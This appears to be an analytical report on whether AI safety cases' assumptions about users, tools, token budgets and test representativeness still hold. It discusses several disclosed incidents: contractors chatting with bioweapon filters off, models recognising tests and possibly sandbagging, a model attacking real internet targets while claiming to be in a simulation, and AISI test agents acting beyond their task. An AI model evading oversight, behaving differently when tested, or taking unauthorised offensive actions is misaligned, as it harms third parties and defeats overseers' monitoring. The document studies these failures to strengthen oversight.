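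A central claim of the August report is that the company's models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. Several other claims depend on it, because Anthropic treats the lack of observed sabotage as evidence that there has been little. The incidents show that this inference also assumes someone is looking for sabotage. The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In its own assessment, Anthropic found that the models had been trying to solve their exercises throughout. The April report had stated that the main monitoring system did not cover most evaluations.

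### Users and effort in a misuse case

The February report also contains a case about misuse, which covers people who want help with a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic assumes these attackers are individuals or small groups with limited resources. It treats better-resourced groups seeking new kinds of weapon as a separate threat, and rates that risk as low but with substantial uncertainty.

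Anthropic uses separate AI systems, called classifiers, to check its more capable models' conversations for dangerous content as they happen. It pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers and searches for widely available "universal jailbreaks", which are prompting techniques that defeat the safeguards across many requests.

The search matters because the safety case assumes that attacks take a certain amount of effort. Once someone publishes a working technique, a novice may be able to copy it in minutes, even if it took an expert weeks to find. Tests of how long attackers need are then no longer informative.

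Anthropic also exempts some users from the classifiers after checking them by hand, so the case assumes that everyone else's conversations pass through the classifiers. This assumption failed for contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that their conversations ran without the biological-weapons filters for eleven months.

When a model has weaker safeguards, the argument for its safety relies more on what the model cannot do. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had less extensive safeguards, and Anthropic described its knowledge of biology and chemistry as noticeably weaker. Such an argument becomes less reliable if users find better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

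### Do tests represent use?

All these cases assume that a model behaves in use much as it does in tests. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities. DeepMind's researchers listed this possibility among their doubts. Anthropic called it the biggest challenge for its tests of whether a model has harmful goals, but judged the risk adequately managed for Opus 4.6.

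To make tests more representative, Anthropic copied instructions and tools from its employees' real work and rejected unrealistic test messages. It altered the model's internal activity to suppress signs that the model had recognised a test, and ran most of the important tests with and without this change. It also examined real conversations from early users, which are not artificial but cannot cover situations that have not yet occurred.

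Models often recognise tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested in 54 to 80 per cent of cases, according to the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*. In February, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 openly reasoned about whether it was in training or in a test about as much as its predecessor did. This reasoning had a moderate effect on its behaviour, mainly on how readily it cooperated with harmful requests.

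Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests. If it behaves the same whether or not it suspects it is being tested, this record is compatible with a true misbehaviour rate of about 0.3 per cent. Now suppose it suspects a test in 800 of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 200 tests show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and they fit a misbehaviour rate of about 1.5 per cent as well as the full 1,000 fitted 0.3 per cent.

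In the worst case, a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. But a model that mentions the possibility of a test may not change its behaviour, and it may mention the possibility just as often during real work. A developer could compare how often the model mentions it in tests and in ordinary use, and check whether its behaviour changes when it does. A large gap would be evidence against the assumption that the model behaves the same way in both settings, although a small one would not rule out suspicion that the model never writes down.

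It is also dangerous for a model to treat reality as a simulation. In one of the 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation while taking offensive actions on the real internet. Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that the setting was real, and judged the model's actions to be consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the setting was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. Tests that only make simulations more realistic would miss this kind of failure.

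Feakins and colleagues criticise the focus on the moment of release. They compare such tests with the bird-strike tests that engineers run on aircraft engines, which are only one step in an argument that also covers decisions made throughout development. An AI safety case with more evidence about development decisions would depend less on tests being representative, though it would still need the tests.

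### Which assumptions have a monitor and a trigger?

The table lists the main deployment assumptions in these cases and two assumptions about the models and their tests. "Silent" marks an assumption that the argument needs but its developers did not state explicitly. The last column is based on the section on what could change the assessment for the April report, and on the February report's summary for the misuse case.

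| Case | Assumption | Stated or silent | Named monitor | Named trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, scheming | Oversight of AI is at least as strong as oversight of employees | Stated | None | None |
| DeepMind, scheming | Memory, tools and instructions do not supply the missing abilities | Silent | None | None |
| DeepMind, scheming | The next models still lack stealth or awareness | Stated | Regular retesting | Informal limit of four months |
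| Anthropic, February, sabotage | Staff can see what the model does | Stated | None for the number of staff | Fewer than 25 technical staff with a meaningful view |
| Anthropic, February, sabotage | Experts take part in critical safety work | Stated | None | A model does nearly all the work without adequate expert review |
| Anthropic, February, sabotage | No major government relies heavily on Claude | Stated | None | Credible evidence of such use |
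| Anthropic, February, sabotage | The model is poor at covert sabotage | Stated | SHADE-Arena | Over 60 per cent |
| Anthropic, February, sabotage | Behaviour in tests represents behaviour in use | Stated | Data from real use | A model that passed the audit attempts an egregious action |
| Anthropic, February, misuse | Attackers cannot copy an easy way around the filters | Silent | Search for public jailbreaks | None |
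| Anthropic, February, misuse | Only vetted users bypass the filters | Silent | Vetting of exempt users only | None |
| Anthropic, April, Mythos Preview | Few outside customers have access | Stated | None | None |
| Anthropic, April, Mythos Preview | Internal use does not change in ways that bring out hidden bad behaviour | Stated | Behaviour monitoring only | None |
| Anthropic, April, Mythos Preview | The model does not know the monitors' weak points | Stated | Asking the model to guess them | None |

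## Are the users still the ones the safety case described?

Assumptions about users determine which safeguards a company thinks it needs. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to fit its access controls to the "group of expected users", according to its Responsible Scaling Policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Most people would get the standard safeguards. A partner that needed weaker ones, for instance to test the model's safety, would first have to pass checks on its trustworthiness and purpose. These checks would compensate for the missing safeguards, but only if they are good and nobody gets the weaker safeguards without passing them.

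More users can raise the risk even if no individual becomes more dangerous. Suppose the hypothetical chatbot company expects ten serious attackers among a million users, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. If the chatbot becomes popular and 100 attackers try, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, even though the safeguards are no weaker.

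The table lists seven properties of users that a safety case may rely on. The claims are invented for the hypothetical company.

| Property | Possible claim | What the company could measure | What limits the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | At most a million people use the chatbot | Active accounts, and devices that several accounts share | One person can open many accounts, and a family can share one |
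| Age | Nearly all users are adults | Stated ages, age estimates, identity checks | People give false ages, and proof requires documents or face scans |
| Skill | Attackers are novices | Expertise that shows in their questions | Experts can ask simple questions, and profiling users is intrusive |
| Intent | Very few users want to do harm | Flagged requests and confirmed misuse | A researcher and an attacker may ask the same question |
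| Vetting | Someone has checked every user with weaker safeguards | Exempt accounts without an approval record | Another firm may do the checking and hold the records |
| Length of conversation | Serious misuse takes weeks of help | Messages per conversation and per account | Some customers do not allow the company to store their data |
| Access channel | Everyone comes through the website | Requests per channel, and the share that the filters checked | A partner's app may hide individual users from the company |

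Vetting and access channels should be the easiest to check, because much of the evidence is in the company's own records and nobody has to read users' conversations. Anthropic still missed a failure of both for eleven months.

### The contractors whom the safety case left out

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic described who could use its more capable models without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions. Users of a government product needed a US Secret or Top Secret clearance, and a few hundred other people had received exemptions after manual vetting. Since November 2025, large organisations had received exemptions only for employees who could show they needed them.

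The list omitted the contractors who converse with Anthropic's models to provide human feedback. The company introduced the classifiers in May 2025, but they did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms until April 2026. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

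The cause was a software flag meant for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a record of the requests the classifiers would have caught.

The contractors broke the misuse case's assumption that only vetted users bypass the classifiers. There were nearly five times as many contractors as exemptions listed outside the government product. Their employers had vetted them, but Anthropic acknowledged in August that many of these firms could not have screened out even the individuals and small groups the misuse case is about. Before April 2026, such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the firms, for example as a red-teamer, who tries to get dangerous answers to test the safeguards.

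The assumption was already false when Anthropic published its February report, in which it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. A monitor that looked only for changes would have missed this, just as it would have missed the error in Boeing's assumption about pilots.

Other kinds of monitoring could not reveal the gap either. A count of flagged requests would have shown zero for the contractors, just as it would if nobody had asked for anything dangerous. Anthropic regularly sent identical test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to check that the classifiers blocked the same content on each, but such a test can't find a gap on a platform it leaves out. The company's searches for public jailbreaks and stolen access keys did not help, because the contractors needed neither. It had given less priority to reviewing conversations after the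 fact because it had not found the results useful enough.

One of the listed checks could have worked. Anthropic periodically inventoried its deployed models on different surfaces and assessed whether the safeguards still applied. But an inventory misses any surface that isn't on its list. A company could instead, for example, start with the total number of exchanges its models processed, which includes those from forgotten channels, and subtract those that the classifiers checked and those from approved exempt accounts. If millions of exchanges remain, the assumption has failed, and the company can find this out without reading any of them.

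Neither The Next Web nor rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the report, explains how Anthropic discovered the gap. An outside tip in April 2026 was about a separate incident on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, again without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it.

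To find out whether anyone had misused the larger gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people typed on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations might have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

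Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. According to rud.is, the reasoning was that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. This is only partly reassuring, because contractors averaged 2,700 exchanges each and could have spread a long project over many short conversations. An attacker in a red-teaming job would also have had a good excuse for asking dangerous questions, and staff read only a small sample of the red-teaming transcripts.

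Anthropic has since corrected its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thinks this is the right concern, and that there is a good chance anyone who claims to have beaten the classifiers had simply found a route around them.

### Experts among the users

Anthropic's February misuse case is about people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. In September 2026 the company disclosed that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", in the words of CBS News (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate, according to Slashdot's summary of a New York Times report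 (*Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons*, 2026).

The scientists' skill matters because Anthropic's separate argument about better-resourced groups may apply to them. In February, Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to cover every way such groups might use a model, partly because doing so could hold back beneficial research. It relied instead on the model's limited abilities. An expert among users assumed to be novices may therefore face fewer safeguards on the work an expert could do.

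More identity checks would be of limited help. A university address can show that a user is probably a biologist, but not what the biologist intends. Asking all users about their profession would also mean collecting personal data from millions of people to learn about a few, and those few could lie.

### Children and age prediction

Many safety arguments for chatbots assume that users are adults, or at least teenagers. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT, and Anthropic requires Claude users to be 18. Nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds in the United States have used an AI chatbot or companion, according to a Common Sense Media survey that the broadcaster OPB reported in October 2026. The survey does not show how many broke a rule, because some services admit younger children with a parent's permission. But given this finding, the assumption that children don't use chatbots is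 hard to defend without further evidence.

A company that wants to know its users' ages can ask for identity documents, which is accurate but intrusive, or it can estimate their ages. OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026, using signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day the user is active. ChatGPT applies stricter safeguards if the system estimates that a user is under 18, and adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie.

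Suppose that such a system, used as an assumption monitor, flags 90 per cent of minors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of adults (both figures are invented). Among a million users, 50,000 of them minors, it would flag 45,000 minors and 47,500 adults, so slightly more than half of the people flagged would be adults. It would also miss 5,000 minors.

The same system can still give a good estimate of the total. If F is the share of accounts flagged, the share of minors is

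(F − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05)

Here F is 9.25 per cent, which gives the correct share of minors, 5 per cent. If F rose to 13.5 per cent, that share would have doubled to 10 per cent. The company would know that its assumption about age had weakened, even though it could not confidently identify which accounts belonged to minors.

The estimate depends on the two error rates, which the company has to measure on accounts whose owners' ages it knows. Children who lie about their age may behave differently from those who don't, and a child who borrows a parent's account leaves the signals of an adult. Age prediction is therefore partial evidence for the assumption, and the company needs to recheck the error rates over time.

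### Conversations longer than the tests

The length of a conversation can enter a safety case in two opposite ways. In the misuse case, an attacker needs a long conversation. Anthropic expected that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, so it worried most about universal jailbreaks and less about techniques that work only briefly.

The company acknowledged that a novice might instead obtain a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. It also expected its classifiers to reduce this risk, but with less confidence. thezvi thinks a single interaction is likely to help substantially. He argues that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few problems, and a single good answer could solve the one that matters.

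Long conversations can weaken the protection for a user in distress. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in longer ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. A developer who tests only short conversations would miss this.

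The same weakening could occur with attackers who need weeks of help, since they are the users most likely to have long conversations. It won't necessarily affect Anthropic's classifiers, which are separate from the model. But a safety case that relies on the model's own refusals should state the length of the longest conversation in its tests.

Monitoring this assumption can be simple. Suppose the company tested conversations of up to 50 messages. It could track the share of real conversations that exceed 50 messages and set a trigger at 1 per cent. Counting messages doesn't show what they contain. If the trigger goes off, the company can test longer conversations, or end conversations at 50 messages until it has tested longer ones.

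Counting messages in each conversation would not catch an attacker who starts a new conversation every day. To catch that attacker, the company must connect requests over time, which requires storing data. According to rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because cyberattacks and weapons projects may consist of requests that each look harmless. This conflicts with the wishes of customers who have asked for no retention.

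Stored data can also show that the user is no longer the person the company approved. Anthropic has seen attackers take over an account or access key and use it against the customer's own systems, employees or customers. It caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests.

### The same model through another channel

People reach the same model through a website, a developer interface, a cloud provider or another firm's app, and the safeguards can differ. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 per cent of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and the rate for Claude was one in three.

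Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had obtained comparable results on the website, so the choice of interface may explain little of the error rate. But if Anthropic is right about the safeguards, developer interface users and website users had different protection, and a test on one interface cannot support a safety claim about the other without evidence that the two match.

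Outside testers are another group of users whose models have different safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that the company's generally released models come with classifiers and other protections, whereas some organisations test earlier versions with reduced safeguards against cyberattacks. After a series of incidents in environments run by such organisations, Anthropic asked all of them to commit to best practices. A safety case for the released model and its public users would not have covered these testers.

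The February practice of sending identical prompts to three environments is a real example of monitoring this assumption. The hypothetical company could do the same by sending 20 known dangerous requests through the website and every partner's app each night, and treating any difference in what gets blocked as a failure. The check needs no data about users, but it does need an up-to-date list of apps and account types, which Anthropic's monitoring of the contractors lacked.

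### Studies that track use over time

AI companies have published several studies of who uses their products and for what. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), whose team included OpenAI staff, examined messages from consumer accounts. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent in June 2024 to 73 per cent in June 2025. Among users whose first names are typically masculine or feminine, the share with feminine names rose from 37 per cent in January 2024 to 52 per cent in July 2025. A safety case from early 2024 that described a mostly male group using ChatGPT largely for work would have been outdated within 18 months.

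The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude, shows that such changes can also reverse. Its September 2025 report found that the share of conversations in which people handed over a whole task had risen from 27 to 39 per cent in about eight months. Overall, people delegated work to Claude slightly more often than they collaborated with it. By November 2025, collaboration was again more common, at 52 per cent of conversations compared with 45 per cent for delegation.

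In the September report, businesses using the developer interface delegated work in 77 per cent of cases, compared with about half for people using the Claude app. A company that tracked only its app would therefore understand its business users poorly.

Outside researchers can now examine some of this evidence. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes an August 2026 pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR worked with the company to study how people use Claude. Outside involvement matters for safety cases because a company has an interest in finding that its assumptions about users still hold.

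These studies can detect changes in large groups but are unlikely to find a rare attacker. If one conversation in ten million belonged to a weapons project, a random sample of a million conversations would include none of those about 90 per cent of the time. Some groups are also missing by design. The ChatGPT study left out users who had said they were under 18, so it can't show whether children use the service.

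Privacy protections also limit what monitoring can reveal. The Economic Index relies on Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), a system in which an AI model summarises conversations and groups similar ones. Clio discards groups with too few users so that analysts do not learn about identifiable people, but this can also hide one person with an unusual and dangerous project. Clio can still reveal coordinated misuse, because many accounts with nearly identical requests form a large group. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines.

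For rare malicious users, companies depend more on investigating individual cases. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and assesses how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of the harm. One confirmed expert attacker would disprove a safety case's claim that all attackers are novices. But finding only novices wouldn't confirm the claim, because such reports cover only the attackers the company caught, and skilled attackers are less likely to be caught.

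## Are the tools and computing budgets still those that were tested?

A capability test shows what a model can do with a particular set of tools, memory, surrounding software and computing budget. If a model without internet access and limited to two million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) fails to break into a network, that is weak evidence about what it could do with a browser, notes from earlier attempts and 50 million tokens. A safety case that relies on what a model cannot do therefore assumes that nobody will give the model more than it had in the tests. Outsiders cannot check this assumption if the developer doesn't describe the whole system, a complaint Barrett and colleagues made about DeepMind's case.

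### An inventory that software can check

Suppose the hypothetical company also sells an agent, a model that carries out tasks by using tools. The testers save the exact test settings in a file, and every night a program compares that file with the settings now in use. The entries in this table are invented.

| Item | In the tests | In use today | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Read one folder | Read one folder | Pass |
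| Web requests | At most 50 per task | At most 50 per task | Pass |
| Email | None | Read and send | Fail |
| Memory | Erased after each task | Kept for 30 days | Fail |
| Tokens | At most 2 million per task | At most 2 million per task | Pass |

If D is the set of permissions the agent has in use, T the set it had in the tests, and b and b_T the two token limits, the assumption holds when

D ⊆ T and b ≤ b_T

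D ⊆ T means that everything in D is also in T. This check is the closest of all the checks on AI deployments to a model-compliance monitor, because software can read both D and T. As with the tank, an alarm shows which condition failed. But a pass shows only that the company's tests still cover the agent's settings, while the tank's test came from a proof of safety.

T has to be a set of tools that the agent had all at once. An agent that could read private files in one test and send email in another never had the chance to email a private file. Ten tools can be combined in 1,023 ways, so testers cannot try every combination, but they can provide all ten together. If the agent can't do something dangerous with all ten, it probably can't do it with five of them. This doesn't hold for tests of whether an agent behaves well, because taking away a tool can make behaviour worse. For example, an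 agent that can no longer ask its user a question may guess instead.

Settings can differ from what the system does, as they did when a software flag switched off Anthropic's filters for its contractors. The company should therefore also compare its records of the agent's actions with the tested list. A single email in those records would show that the agent had email access, even if the settings file listed none.

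### Tools that a list cannot describe

An inventory works best for tools that do one thing. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of an agent's access to a user's Google Drive. The user can enable a tool made for Google Drive, but the agent can also get in through a browser if it has the login details, or by running code if it has an access key. Removing the Google Drive tool would close only one of these three routes.

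A browser or a shell (a tool for running commands on a computer) is one line in the inventory but allows an enormous range of actions. Stein points out that a browser can download both a file the agent needs and malware. He suggests that permissions for a general tool could depend on the context in which the agent uses it, and that large payments could require a person to confirm their identity. A company could also list what the agent can reach through its tools, such as websites, accounts and access keys. Software can check that list too, but a single website on it may offer thousands of functions.

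Customers can also add tools that the company never tested. Many do so through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting agents to outside programs. Each program, called an MCP server, offers the agent one or more tools. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, quotes the documentation's warning that a server on the user's machine "runs with your user account permissions". A server that a customer installs to read a calendar may therefore be able to open all of the customer's files.

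The configuration files on such a machine show which agents and connectors are installed, even when none is running. But these files are usually on the customer's computer, where the developer can't read them, and *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that a public catalogue of attack techniques includes modifying them. The developer may have a partial view from its own servers, because a model normally needs a description of each tool to use it. The developer could log those descriptions and compare them with the tested list. A description doesn't prove what a tool does, and a name is even weaker evidence, because agents that use MCP can connect a tool's name to the wrong provider. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) measures this problem.

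The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, has no inventory of the tools and computing budgets in use. Users choose the tools, memory and computing budget, and can remove any limit. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A safety case for an open-weight model can't rely on monitoring to keep users within the tested conditions. Its developer has to test the model with the best tools and largest budgets that users are likely to have, including some that will appear only after release.

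### How fast tool access has changed

Stein collected 177,436 publicly available MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, and used an AI model to sort them by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read information, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending money. Over the 16 months, action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads. General-purpose tools such as browsers, which are the hardest to describe in an inventory, rose from 41 to 50 per cent. The number of MCP servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. A safety case from late 2024 that assumed agents mostly read information would have been out of date by early 2026.

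Downloads are only a rough measure of use. Stein had download figures for about a fifth of the servers, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. The data also leave out companies' private tools. Human reviewers agreed with 81 per cent of the AI model's labels for perception, reasoning and action, but only 72 per cent of its labels for general-purpose tools. The shift towards action tools is probably real, because action tools also rose from 21 to 71 per cent of the tools published by registered companies.

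Public tools can also give early warning. An unofficial connector for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its own product and eight months before OpenAI did. A company could treat the spread of a new kind of tool as a "signpost", in Leveson's term, and test its agent with that kind of tool before customers start adding it.

This will become harder as agents write more of the tools themselves. The share of new MCP servers with signs of being created with AI help rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026. Stein warns that tracking public tools will stop being useful if agents build their own whenever they need them. A company's inventory would have the same problem, because an agent that can run code can write a program that nobody has listed.

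### The same model in a different setup

Even when the listed tools are the same, the software around a model can change its results, for example by letting the model try again instead of accepting only its first answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that allowing further answers raised the share of tasks solved on a software engineering test by about 14 percentage points on average. If a safety case sets a trigger score on a test of a dangerous ability, a difference of this size could decide whether the model reaches it. The effect on tests of dangerous abilities could be smaller or larger than on the software engineering test.

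How the setup handles memory matters, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and eventually runs out of room in long tasks. The testers for AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) used software that condenses a model's earlier work so that it can continue. Without something like this, most of a large token budget would be useless. AISI could not determine exactly how much of the models' success was due to the software.

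A customer who writes better software can make an agent more capable without adding a tool or raising a limit. An inventory can record that the agent's memory is on, but not how well it works. The company could instead rerun its tests every few months with the best publicly available setups, and consider the assumption failed if the score is much higher.

Testing under realistic conditions can itself be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how testers gave agents the internet access an attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real targets outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and introduced tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring before it resumed most of its testing. Such controls are sensible, but if they block tools that the agent will have in deployment,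 the test no longer covers those tools. Testers then need to simulate the internet convincingly or allow for the difference.

### Agents that work in groups

Many tests examine one agent at a time, but customers may run dozens together. Stein warns that many agents acting at once could cause cascading effects. Agents with similar training tend to act alike, so if many of them managed money, they could withdraw it at the same time and cause something like a bank run. He describes such risks as mostly theoretical so far.

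Agents might also imitate one another. Suppose that four of 100 agents would cheat on a task if each worked alone. If four other agents can see the work of each cheater, and no agent can see more than one of them, 16 agents see cheating. If half of those 16 copied it, the number of cheaters would triple to 12, and agents that can see the new cheaters might copy them too.

Testing agents one at a time would reveal neither problem, so a safety case should not base its claims about a group only on tests of its members. The inventory should therefore include the number of agents working together and whether they can see one another's work. Software can count the agents on a task and record which of them share files or messages.

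### When the model itself changes

The model itself can also change while its name stays the same. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company network, in three of ten attempts in April 2026. AISI later tested a newer version under the same name, which succeeded in six of ten. Ten attempts each are too few to establish that the newer version was better at this exercise, but it also completed another simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. An inventory should therefore identify the model by a digital fingerprint of its parameters, which changes whenever the parameters do.

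A fingerprint would help little with a model that kept learning from its users. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose parameters change each time a user accepts or corrects a suggestion. Some users object when it refuses a request, most of them for good reasons. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it may gradually refuse less often, even if nobody attacks it. After six months, the tests run before launch would no longer describe the model in use.

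This differs from a memory of earlier conversations, which does not change the model's parameters. A company can delete a harmful note from an agent's memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful learned behavior from a model's parameters.

Oxford AIGI proposes limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state before it must be tested again, and logging what the model learns. Neither idea is fully developed. With repeated testing, the model could learn from the tests and get better at passing them. A company could avoid this by testing a frozen copy each night and discarding it afterwards. In January 2026, Oxford AIGI wrote that leading models did not yet learn in this way at scale, so for now the concern is about possible future designs.

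### How ability grows with the token budget

Most tests limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, to keep costs down. Higher limits used to rarely change the results, because models got stuck early, but this has changed, especially in cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task that a model has an 80 per cent chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person needs. For the leading models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

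According to AISI, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for a safety case. For example, The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

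The effect of a larger budget varies greatly by subject. McFadyen and colleagues compared the usual budgets for five tests with larger budgets, using six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the highest.

| Test | Subject | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
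| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains were small for different reasons. The two software tests already allow large budgets, so there was less left to gain. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

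McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's repeated answers was right. This scoring overstates what ordinary users get, because they may not know which answer is correct. It is more realistic for attackers who can see whether a break-in worked. Feedback improved results on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated answers added 25 points when the model was told whether each one was right and 9 points when it wasn't.

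On AISI's cyber tasks, all ten models examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. If a test stops while a model is still improving, its score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. A safety case should therefore report scores at several budgets. If the score stopped rising well below the limit, a somewhat larger budget in deployment probably matters little. If the score was still rising at the limit, the limit is one of the assumptions that most need monitoring.

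In the March study, success rates rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled:

s(b) = s₀ + k·log₂(b/b₀)

Here s₀ is the success rate at the starting budget b₀, and k is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so k is about 5.4 points. If a safety case treats 20 per cent as dangerous, the model would pass a test with 2 million tokens but reach the dangerous level at about 14 million. The formula must fail at large enough budgets, because a success rate can't exceed 100 per cent.

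At the larger limit of 50 million tokens, AISI spent about $10 on an average attempt and less than $60 on the most expensive one. Testers' costs add up because they run many tasks many times, but an attacker may need only one success.

Newer models also gain more from large token budgets. Among models from the year before its estimate, AISI found that the length of cyber task models could complete grew about 60 per cent faster, on a logarithmic scale, when measured with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. For example, a length that doubles every 4.7 months grows about sixfold in a year, while a trend 60 per cent steeper gives about 17-fold growth. A company that uses tests with small token budgets to choose a safety margin for next year's models could therefore make the margin much too small.

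The newest results show how quickly such a margin can disappear. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models got into the institute's hardest simulated network on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). This makes it hard to defend an assumption that only well-funded groups can pay for this much computing. The result doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company, because the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network,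 and an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

### Why a limit per task is not enough

A user who reaches a limit can start again. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 45 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90 per cent. At $10 per attempt, all 45 cost $450.

But the attempts may not be independent. A model that succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts across 100 tasks may have a small chance on each task, or it may always solve the same five and never the other 95. Repeated attempts help only in the first case. Testers have to run each task several times to tell the two cases apart, and McFadyen and colleagues ran each at least five times. They found that newer models solve more tasks and, on most tests, solve them more reliably.

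*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving as the budget grew, but each increase eventually helped less, and beyond a certain point, splitting the tokens across several independent sessions improved results more than running one longer session. A limit on each session might therefore do little to restrict a user who can run many.

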